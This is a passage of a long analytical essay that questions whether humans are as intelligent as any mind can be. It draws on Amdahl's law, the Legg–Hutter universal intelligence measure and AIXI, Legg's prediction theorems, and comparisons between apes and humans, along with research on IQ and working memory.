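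On Carlsmith's central estimate, running one mind at 10,000 times human speed would take 10^19 operations a second. In 2020 that required about 100,000 high-end chips, costing around a billion dollars in total, so a thousand such minds would have cost a trillion dollars. Chips have improved since then, but engineers would also have to make the chips work together closely enough to complete each thought 10,000 times faster.

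A thousand researchers also don't necessarily make progress a thousand times faster than one, because they may have to wait for each other's results. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), how much AI research can be done in parallel is a critical and overlooked factor in whether runaway progress will happen.

Amdahl's law sets a stricter limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest. If a fraction *f* of the work can't go any faster and everything else goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster.

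A ten-year research project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours, but the project would still take about a year and eight hours, so it would be done just under ten times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save less than eight more hours.

Kelly makes a related criticism of what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, which take time because living things grow at their own pace.

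Amdahl's law is sound, but the share of a project spent on experiments isn't fixed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test takes a day. Testing them one after another could take nearly three years. A cleverer researcher numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number as ten binary digits. She mixes a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, does the same for each of the other nine digits, and tests all ten mixtures at once. If a mixture is contaminated, the bad sample's number has a 1 for that digit, and if it is clean, a 0, so the results identify the bad sample after a single day.

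Most experiments aren't so easy to combine, and no design can make a clinical trial produce five-year results in a week. In mathematics, progress often requires only more thinking. A mind whose only advantages were speed and numbers would therefore gain its largest lead in subjects like mathematics and its smallest in subjects like medicine.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. This is far slower than a century in four days, but the estimate already assumes that experiments won't delay progress too much. If a tenth of the work had to proceed at its present pace, a century of progress would take at least ten years. For it to take five, that share could be at most a twentieth. Even with a tenfold speed-up, ten years of research would cover as much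 ground as we have covered since the 1920s, and whoever had the speed-up first would have a large advantage over everyone else.

### Can humans add the same hardware?

Deutsch answered in the interview that humans could add the same speed and memory. Patel doubted that this would be easy, but they soon moved on to software. A commenter in *What To Do* objected to Egan's similar assumption that people would always manage to get any new tools they needed to keep up with an AI, and to use them well.

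Amdahl's law makes this objection more precise, because it also applies to people with added hardware. If a tenth of a person's thinking still happens in her biological brain at the usual speed, no computer can make her more than about ten times faster. To keep up with a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, she would have to move all but about one ten-thousandth of her thinking onto the machine. A better connection between her brain and the computer wouldn't help unless her brain also had almost nothing left to do.

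Deutsch could reply that she should move her whole mind onto the computer. If a computer can run a fast artificial mind, then by his principle it could also run a copy of hers, and the copy would think as fast as the artificial mind. Nobody can do this yet, but it doesn't seem to violate any law of physics.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a blog post critical of Deutsch, objects that such radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence instead of showing that humans were universal all along. I'm not sure "kind" is the right word, since a faster copy of a person might have the same memories, opinions and sense of humour.

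But the objection does count against the strong claim, because people who must first become software on a much faster machine aren't maximally intelligent already.

Timing matters too. If an AI ran at 10,000 times human speed for a month before anyone copied a human mind onto similar hardware, the copy would start more than 800 years of thinking behind the AI, even though it would run just as fast.

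## Do formal measures of intelligence rate all universal agents equally?

The strong claim relies on premise 3, that speed is not part of intelligence. But a measure of intelligence that leaves out time completely can still give different scores to two agents that run on identical computers.

### Scoring an agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed correctly. The agent tries to get as much reward as it can, so the rewards determine its goal.

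Their formula for an agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action (or gives the probability of each possible action) after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a Turing machine can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
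- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some chosen universal machine, which they call the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, or "universal intelligence".

An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or about a thousandth, and each extra bit halves the weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and continues with 58.

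Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of the score how long an agent thinks and how much memory it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Other researchers disagree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter's measure is much more favorable to the equivalence argument, because it doesn't penalize agents for being slow.

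### Two agents on the same computer

Legg and Hutter describe two simple games. In the alternation game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round, and round *k* pays 2^−*k* if the choice differs from the previous one. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a slide. It can rest, which pays 2^−(*k*+4), or climb, which pays nothing. In the round after a climb, it slides down whatever it does, which pays 2^−*k*.

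Suppose two agents run on identical universal computers and, for simplicity, already know the rules. The short-sighted agent picks the action with the highest reward in the current round, while the far-sighted agent picks the action that leads to the highest total reward over the next two rounds.

Both agents switch every time in the alternation game. The first round gives no reward, because there is no earlier choice to differ from, so each agent earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. In the slide game, the short-sighted agent always rests and earns 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. The far-sighted agent climbs in odd rounds and slides in even rounds, earning 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

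If the shortest programs for the two games were two and three bits long (real ones would be longer), the weights would be 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Alternation, weight 1/4 | Slide, weight 1/8 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agent | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.133 |
| Far-sighted agent | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

Giving the short-sighted agent a million years between rounds wouldn't change its total reward. It would still compare the rewards for the current round, find that resting gives a higher reward than climbing, and rest. The two computers can compute the same functions, but the agents running on them don't do equally well.

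The full measure covers infinitely many environments, and it favors agents that do well in many of them. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score below a very simple program that keeps statistics on how much reward each action has earned. Deep Blue can play only one complicated game, while the simple program can pick up easy patterns in almost any environment.

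They don't know how well a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wonder whether humans would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms. A practical test could only estimate a human's score, because a computer can approach the exact value only in the limit (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

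### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, weighting them as the formula does. After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments that made the observation likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

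Nobody can build AIXI, partly because no program can compute K. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order, finds the first whose shortest program is more than a million bits long, and prints it. But our program might be only a few thousand bits long, which contradicts the string's shortest program being more than a million bits long.

No other method can compute AIXI's behaviour either. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program is guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's next action, even if it can keep revising its guess. A program could settle on the right action for an agent that gets almost as much reward as AIXI.

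A computable agent can therefore never match AIXI's score, at least if agents act forever, but it can come as close as you like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the measure in which rewards in the distant future count for very little. An agent with a table of AIXI's first thousand or million actions could do anything afterwards and lose very little of its score. Such a table is finite, so some program contains it, even though nobody knows how to work out the entries.

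So there is no best computable agent, because AIXI scores higher than any of them and some other computable agent always scores in between. If human behaviour is computable, as Deutsch's physical principle implies, then for any human there is a possible machine with a higher score. The equivalence argument already grants people unlimited time, so its proponents can't object that real people die. The machine's lead might be tiny, though, so this doesn't show that a superintelligence is possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that with the right algorithms the score rises continuously with more computation and data.

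It may seem strange to call a table of memorised actions intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block raised this objection to Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. He pointed out that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent succeeds. They give the same answer to Searle's Chinese Room, because they think understanding matters only if it affects what an agent can achieve.

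### A sequence that fools the predictor every time

No computable agent does best everywhere. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) argues this for agents that only predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s.

For any program that predicts the next binary digit from the digits so far, there is a computable sequence on which every prediction is wrong. The first digit is the opposite of what the program predicts before it has any input, and each later digit is the opposite of what it predicts from the digits before it. The sequence is computable because another program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each answer.

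Consider a predictor that always chooses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, which a child could continue, but this predictor will never get a single digit right.

A slightly longer program predicts the sequence perfectly by running the first predictor and outputting the opposite digit. But this second program is wrong about every digit of 0000…, which the first predictor gets right. A third program could run both and follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, using the first in a tie. It would learn both sequences, but it would be wrong about every digit of 1101010…, which is the alternating sequence with an extra 1 at the front. A fourth program could learn that one too, and so on forever.

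Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because a sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor is less likely to choose. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

If a person's predictions are computable, then there is a sequence that she predicts wrongly at every step, even with unlimited time and paper. Noticing that she is always wrong and switching to the opposite answer would not help, because the switch would be part of how she makes predictions, and the sequence reverses whatever she finally says. A program slightly longer than a complete description of her would predict the sequence perfectly.

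Legg uses this argument to prove that powerful predictors must be complex. He measures the complexity of a predictor or a sequence by the length of its shortest program. The sequence that a predictor fails to learn can be only slightly more complex than the predictor, because its program needs only a few extra instructions to reverse the predictions. Suppose those instructions take 100 bits. A 5,000-bit predictor then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 5,100 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be at least about 999,900 bits long.

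A predictor learns a sequence, in this sense, if it eventually stops making mistakes about it. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so a short program can't make up for its simplicity by running longer. He says the result also applies to agents that pursue rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn rewards.

He also proves that predictors of this power exist and needn't be much longer than the minimum. But beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular program is one of them.

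But the theorem is less damaging to the equivalence argument than it looks, because the sequences that require complex predictors are very slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short program can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, apart perhaps from some early digits. After seeing *n* digits, the program runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps. It then predicts the digit that comes next in the output of the first program that matches all the digits so far. A person with unlimited time could do this by hand, and it would probably work for any pattern she was likely to meet. Like Levin search, however, it can be impractically slow. After 100 digits, a single prediction could take about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60.

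### The computer and the program it runs

The strong claim is about agents, which already have a program, whereas computability theory compares machines by the programs they could run. The natural defence of premise 3 is that the short-sighted agent could have done better with the far-sighted program, which its computer can run. But installing that program would replace the short-sighted agent with the far-sighted one, so the far-sighted agent would be playing the game.

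In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) accepts that no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine. But he says that a machine's intelligence is "inherent to its program", because a machine without a program wouldn't act at all, let alone intelligently.

Premise 3 could therefore mean two things. If an agent's range includes every program anybody could install on it, then a new laptop with nothing on it is already as intelligent as anything can be. If the range includes only what the agent does with the program it has, then premise 2 doesn't imply that universal agents are equally intelligent.

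Casares and Deutsch have a better answer, which is that people can change their own programs. Someone who kept losing the slide game might try climbing, and if a friend explained the trick, she could use it straight away. She would therefore score higher than the short-sighted agent. But π includes the agent's response to every possible history, so her score already reflects everything she would learn and every change she would make to her methods. Two people who can both change their own programs may not be equally good at it.

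### Who chooses the weights?

The weakest part of the measure is the reference machine. Changing it can make a program longer or shorter by only a limited number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter knew that this could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

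Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend heavily on the reference machine if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any agent, even AIXI, there is a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to one environment, where agents that start with that agent's first action never receive any reward and all others receive the full reward. With this machine, the agent will score less than 0.001. With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing will score close to the maximum.

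AIXI can also perform badly if its own starting weights are bad. Suppose it is nearly certain that abandoning some routine would mean no reward ever again. It will then keep to the routine as long as the rewards are reasonably good, so it will never find out that it was wrong. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), making the agent explore more can reduce this problem.

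One of these results provides the equality that the equivalence argument needs, by showing that if agents live for a fixed number of rounds, some reference machine gives them all the same score. Every program for this machine must begin with a list of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each round of the agent's life. In each round marked 1, the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions. All the lists have equal weight, so for every environment that rewards going left, another with the same weight rewards going right. No strategy is therefore better than any other on average, much as in the No Free Lunch theorem.

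So at least one formal measure rates all universal agents equally. But it also gives that score to an agent that tosses a coin before every action, and to one that never acts. Leike and Hutter call the measure's reference machine unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but found that his method gave no answer.

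Leike and Hutter's results mean that a higher score doesn't mathematically prove that one agent is more intelligent than another. But scores still differ on most of the machines they discuss, and changing the machine only changes which agent scores higher, so the results don't show that universal agents are equal.

Another objection is to giving simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, as a basis for the weights. This objection doesn't change how the agents rank in the two games. The far-sighted agent earns more than its rival in the slide game and no less in the other, so it would score higher under any weights that gave the slide game some weight.

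No agent can outperform a differently behaving agent in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse. Even AIXI would lose to many agents in the environments we care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads.

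### Is there a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do but don't think a single number can measure it, because they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the great many possible goals and environments. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally plausible model might give it a very different score. They call intelligence "massively multidimensional". People are good at learning languages and bad at remembering digits, and an AI may have a completely different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

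Pinker reached a similar conclusion in his debate with Aaronson. If superintelligence just meant an enormous IQ score, he said, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have doubted in much the same way that one device would ever play music, do difficult calculations and let you talk to your friends. These abilities have little in common, but a universal machine can have all of them. This is a good reply to the claim that no single invention could be better than us at many unrelated things, but it doesn't show that those things have a natural common scale.

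Chilson and Schwitzgebel think an AI with an uneven mixture of abilities is much more likely than one that surpasses us at virtually everything. But their view doesn't support the strong claim. If there is no single scale of intelligence, humans can't be at the top of it. Another mind could also still be better than us at every task we care about, and we could establish this one task at a time, without combining the results into a single score.

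## Could there be a step above humans like the step from ape to human?

Humans and chimpanzees are one real case of a mind outclassing a similar mind at nearly everything we care about. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, calls the comparison with superhuman AI "pretty compelling", because we are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and we control the future of life on Earth, including theirs. If one such step was possible, another mind might surpass ours as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

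Defenders of the equivalence argument answer that this step can happen only once. They hold that other animals can learn only a limited range of things, while humans can already learn anything that any mind can learn.

One of Egan's defenders adds that the analogy fails when extended to less intelligent animals. If something could be to us as we are to dogs, there should also be an animal that is to dogs as dogs are to us. Fish are the obvious candidate, but they aren't trying to comprehend anything, so they don't find dogs incomprehensible.

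The defender is right that the step from ape to human doesn't prove another step is possible. But shortly before humans appeared, a chimpanzee who could argue might have made much the same case by comparing chimpanzees with ants. It could have pointed out that chimpanzees make tools and learn from each other, and concluded that the big step had already happened. Whether the human version of the argument is any better depends on what the step from ape to human consisted of.

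### What changed between apes and humans?

Our ancestors may have crossed a threshold when they became able to combine symbols without limit. Apes can learn symbols. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, a bonobo called Kanzi responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. But apes do very little with the symbols they learn. Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs. Nim's longest utterance had sixteen signs, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders.

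Someone who uses 125 signs one at a time can convey 125 messages. If she can arrange them in sentences of five, there are 125^5 possible sequences, or about 30 billion. Most would be nonsense, but if sentences can be any length, the number that make sense is unlimited. If this is what separates us from apes, there is a good case that the step happens only once, because no ability can produce more than an unlimited number of sentences. But two people who speak the same language can form the same unlimited set of sentences, and one may be much better at finding the true and useful ones.

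Another possibility is that we just have more of what apes have. The table gives approximate numbers of neurons, mostly from work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which carries out much of perception, planning and language.

| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (estimated from brain size) | 7 billion |
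| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 6 billion |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The number of neurons in the cortex seems a better guide to intelligence, and we have a little more than twice as many there as chimpanzees do. Even that isn't a reliable measure, because Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than we have.

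We may also have more working memory, which holds what we are thinking about at the moment. Wolfram writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that adults can keep perhaps five or seven items there, and other animals fewer. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that chimpanzees manage only about two, and pointed out that some never learn to crack nuts with stones, which requires coordinating a nut, a hammer and an anvil.

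A young chimpanzee called Ayumu seems to contradict this because he outscored university students on a memory task, but he had practised far more than they had, and the task tests memory for positions, not how many ideas a mind can combine. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals for about a fifth of a second, covered them with white squares, and had him touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 80% of the trials right, roughly twice as many as the students. Later researchers found that people could match him after practice.

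If doubling the cortex and adding a few items to working memory took us from simple tools to nuclear physics, it would be strange if another doubling had no effect. Aaronson says the body's limited energy supply and the size of the birth canal kept our brains small, but these wouldn't limit a machine. On this account another large step looks likely, though nobody knows how large.

Joseph Henrich, another anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans succeed mostly because of culture, which lets us inherit solutions that no individual could have worked out. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback after weeks of eating nardoo, a fern with an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local Yandruwandha people also ate nardoo, but they had inherited a way of preparing it that seems to have made it safe.

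Our ancestors of 20,000 years ago had brains about as good as ours, so culture must account for nearly everything we can do that they couldn't. But it can't account for the whole difference between us and apes. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son. After nine months, Gua could respond to many spoken requests but hadn't learned to say a word, while the boy had started to copy her barks for food. Gua may have failed to speak because she couldn't control her voice well enough, but Nim, a chimpanzee who was taught signs, didn't get much further. Something about human brains must make them better at learning what other people know.

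If culture explains most of the step from ape to human, a further step could come from minds that pass on more of what they learn, even if they aren't a higher kind of mind. An AI can pass on everything it has learned by copying itself. A civilisation of such minds might have technology that bewilders us, as gunpowder would have bewildered a medieval lord who saw it for the first time. But nothing in this account suggests that we couldn't learn how that technology worked.

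### Does general intelligence have a sharp threshold?

Thane Ruthenis makes the most detailed case for a sharp threshold in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay about the danger from AI. He thinks a mind is either generally intelligent or not, just as a system either is or isn't Turing-complete.

Ruthenis first claims that humans can model any mathematical object. We can also group objects into larger ones that follow their own rules, as when we treat a mass of traders as a market. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, we can understand any part of it, subject to limits on memory and processing. He adds that any capable mind would need the same ability. A mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it must work with summaries, and it can't know in advance what kind of summary the next problem will require.

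Ruthenis thinks that Turing completeness only lets a mind build new concepts, and that general intelligence is a method of planning that can use any concept as soon as the mind has built it. He imagines somebody who has forgotten how to play noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to prepare for an opponent who moves at random. She can work out from the rules, without trial and error, that the centre square is valuable because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the other squares on two. An animal, he says, has to try a new fruit to learn what to do with it.

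Ruthenis still expects minds above the threshold to differ in computing power, working memory, and how often they use their general intelligence at all. He thinks an AI only slightly above the human level could wipe us out. Someone can therefore believe that there is a sharp threshold and that we have crossed it, yet reject the strong claim.

A commenter, cfoster0, asked what changes at the threshold. It could be the mind's basic design, but a simple controller with enough memory is already universal, so many animals would have crossed the threshold too. It could be the algorithm, but computer scientists have had general-purpose planning methods for decades, and these are too inefficient to explain human success. That leaves the concepts and methods that people learn, which cfoster0 pointed out culture accumulates gradually.

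Ruthenis replied that language and culture must depend on the general ability, because they would be useless to a mind that couldn't plan with the concepts it acquired. cfoster0 thought it simpler to suppose that animals lack only language and culture than that they also lack a special planning method, especially since animals, too, build models and experiment with strategies. Gua and Nim are a problem for this theory, because they fell far behind despite having human teachers. But their failure shows only that apes lack some ability, not that a mind must have either all of that ability or none.

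In the discussion of Ruthenis's essay, another commenter used a geometric series to illustrate how a gradual change can produce a sudden one. The sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … equals *a*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is between 0 and 1. As *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum rises from 2*a* to 10*a*. When *r* reaches 1, the sum grows without limit.

The same formula could describe culture. Suppose each generation discovers an amount *a* of new knowledge and inherits a fraction *r* of everything the previous generation knew. A species that passes on half its knowledge will never have more than 2*a*. One that passes on 90% levels off at 10*a*, and one that passes on 99% levels off at 100*a*. A species that loses nothing has crossed a threshold, and its knowledge keeps growing forever. Two species on either side of that threshold could have almost identical brains but very different civilisations. The threshold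 would apply to the accumulation of knowledge, and individual minds could keep improving long after their species had crossed it.

Ruthenis also argues that if humans weren't fully general, some things would baffle us completely. For example, we might see octopuses repeatedly get what they wanted by methods that no human could understand. We don't see this, but that may show only that we are smarter than octopuses. Ruthenis replies that without general intelligence, no mind would be smarter than another, and minds would only specialise in different tasks. Yet people usefully describe some species as smarter than others without assuming that the smarter ones can learn everything.

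### Just clever enough to start farming

One of Egan's critics objects that a human ceiling would be a strange coincidence. If there is only one level of general intelligence, it seems to take a miracle for that level to be exactly the one hominids needed to start an agricultural civilisation. There seems to be no such coincidence if there are many levels and hominids got smarter until they reached one that was high enough.

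Suppose starting a civilisation takes an intelligence of 50 on some scale, and the highest possible intelligence is equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 100. The chance that the highest possible intelligence is exactly 50 is 1 in 51, or about 2%. These numbers are invented, but the chance will be low whenever the maximum could be at many different levels.

A related argument is that humans probably have close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, because in evolutionary terms they began building them almost as soon as they were intelligent enough. Similarly, the first amphibian to come ashore to hunt insects was not the best possible land animal.

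Defenders can reply that the 2% figure depends on assuming that the two levels are unrelated. If only a species that can learn anything can build a civilisation, then the level needed for civilisation is also the highest level of general intelligence, and the match is not a coincidence. Similarly, it is not a coincidence that an aircraft leaves the ground at the speed at which its wings can lift it.

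But the reply needs a threshold that is both the minimum for civilisation and the maximum for minds. Turing completeness is a maximum, at least for the range of functions a system can compute, but it is too easy to reach to explain civilisation, since even Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is Turing complete. The ability to combine symbols, or to plan with new concepts, is a much better candidate for what made civilisation possible, but no theorem rules out having more or less of it. Until defenders can name a threshold that is both, the coincidence remains a good reason to doubt that humans are as intelligent as anything can be.

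The history of farming is weaker evidence than either side might hope. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. It started independently in several places, including New Guinea and the Americas, whose populations had been separated from each other for many thousands of years. They are unlikely to have crossed the same mental threshold separately, so their common ancestors probably already had the ability to farm but lacked the right climate or enough accumulated knowledge. If so, humans could have been more than clever enough for civilisation long before they started one.

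### Can anyone learn quantum field theory?

People share a brain design, yet some master quantum field theory while others apparently can't learn school algebra. One critic asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90. If a sharp line separates universal learners from other people, defenders of the idea should be able to say roughly where it is. If ability comes in degrees, some mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

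Defenders reply that if our species crossed the line only recently, some people may still fall below it. They also say that a damaged brain no more refutes human universality than a broken laptop refutes the universality of laptops. They think almost anyone else could understand a theorem by Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, if they studied it full time and had experts to answer their questions.

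Deutsch attributes most differences between people to their interests and what they already know. When Patel asked why less able people would choose badly paid, undemanding work, Deutsch said that calling other jobs "cognitively demanding" begs the question, since people may simply not want to do them. Patel also mentioned that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch answered that anyone who measures enough things will find correlations.

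Research on intelligence gives Deutsch some support. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points. Average scores in many countries also rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

But the link between brain size and intelligence isn't an accident of measuring too many things. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24. Squaring this gives about 0.06, so brain size is associated with only about 6% of the variation in test scores, and most of the variation must have other sources.

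Interest also seems to explain less than Deutsch suggests. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported in 2022 that offering people money to try harder on a test changed their scores only slightly, although trying harder for a few minutes is not the same as being interested for years.

If twins score alike because parents respond to something in their appearance, as he suggests, then unrelated people who look alike should also turn out alike. Nancy Segal, a psychologist who studies twins, tested pairs of unrelated lookalikes and found hardly any similarity in personality. She didn't compare their IQs, so this is only indirect evidence against his suggestion.

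In 2010, Stephen Hsu and James Schombert examined five years of student records from the University of Oregon to see whether advanced physics requires a minimum level of ability. Students who had scored below about 600 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, very rarely got excellent grades in advanced physics or mathematics. They found no similar cut-off in history, English, sociology or biology. Deutsch could reply that the SAT measures what students have already learned, and the records don't show what the low scorers could have done with ten more years.

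This evidence makes it hard to believe that interest and knowledge explain all the differences between people. The studies measure only what people achieve in a limited time, so they don't show that any idea is permanently closed to anyone, but they still make the strong claim less plausible. Small differences between brains of the same design seem to help explain why one person struggles with fractions while another does research in physics. A mind with a very different design might surpass the physicist by a much wider gap.

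### Ideas too big to hold in mind

"The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is a grammatical English sentence, but few people understand it at first. They have to hold three nouns in mind until the verbs arrive, then match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order. With a pencil, it is easy to work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Wolfram thinks that a bigger brain with more working memory could follow much deeper nesting without writing anything down.

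Graeme Halford and colleagues measured a similar limit in 2005. They asked people experienced in interpreting data to work with graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, a drug's effect might depend on a patient's age, and the difference age makes might depend on weight. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better than guessing.

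Writing the variables down lets us work on a few at a time. But if they all interact, like the fifty numbers in the long proof, we can calculate every result correctly and still not see what to change.

Computers can help further, often by doing what we can't. Wolfram points out that people learned to fly helicopters but couldn't control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the control. A notebook wouldn't have helped, because a pilot couldn't have consulted it quickly enough to prevent a crash. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins, but biologists don't learn to make such predictions themselves by using it.

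Although Wolfram thinks that computation has a low ceiling, he says that brains don't do "computation in general". They look for regularities that let them skip most of the work. For example, we can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking every molecule. He argues that the world contains infinitely many such shortcuts and that a bigger brain could keep more of them in mind. The ceiling on computation doesn't limit how many shortcuts a mind can use.

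Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain might manage millions of common words, where human languages tend to have about 30,000, so it could say in one word what takes us a sentence. It might also find abstraction easier. Doubling is an operation on numbers, while "do it ten times" is an operation on operations. Applied to doubling, it multiplies a number by 1,024, but it can also apply to halving or any other repeatable operation. Users of Wolfram's programming language can learn to think this way, but he finds that they often need months or years of examples first and usually climb only one level of abstraction at a time.

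Wolfram also expects bigger brains to find "grand analogies" between distant subjects, such as an idea from relativity that applies to evolution. A set of 1,000 specialities would contain 499,500 pairs, and someone who has mastered three has covered only three of those pairs. A mind that had mastered all 1,000 could look for connections between any two. Human specialists can work together, but they first need a reason to think they have something to discuss.

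These are guesses, and Wolfram's comparison with cats is shaky. He gives cats about 100 million neurons and humans 100 billion, but Débora Jardim-Messeder and colleagues reported in 2017 that a cat's cortex alone has about 250 million, so the step from cat to human was smaller than he suggests. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller increase was enough for language. Wolfram also notes that artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew, which is some evidence that there can be more than one threshold.

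Wolfram thinks that a much larger mind could give us simplified explanations, but that we might miss most of its thinking, like a dog hearing a conversation about philosophy and catching only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he also says most higher abstractions don't feel fundamentally different once he understands them. Both could be true if a person could learn any one of the larger mind's ideas, but not enough of them in a lifetime to follow what it was doing.

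## Does a limit on social intelligence apply to science and technology?

According to the equivalence argument, intelligence has a single upper limit and humans have reached it. One reply is that a limit on social intelligence wouldn't limit scientific and technological intelligence. Social intelligence is skill at understanding, predicting, persuading and cooperating with other minds, while scientific and technological intelligence is skill at finding out how the world works and using that knowledge to build things. People could be about as good at dealing with each other as anything can be and still be poor physicists compared with some other mind.

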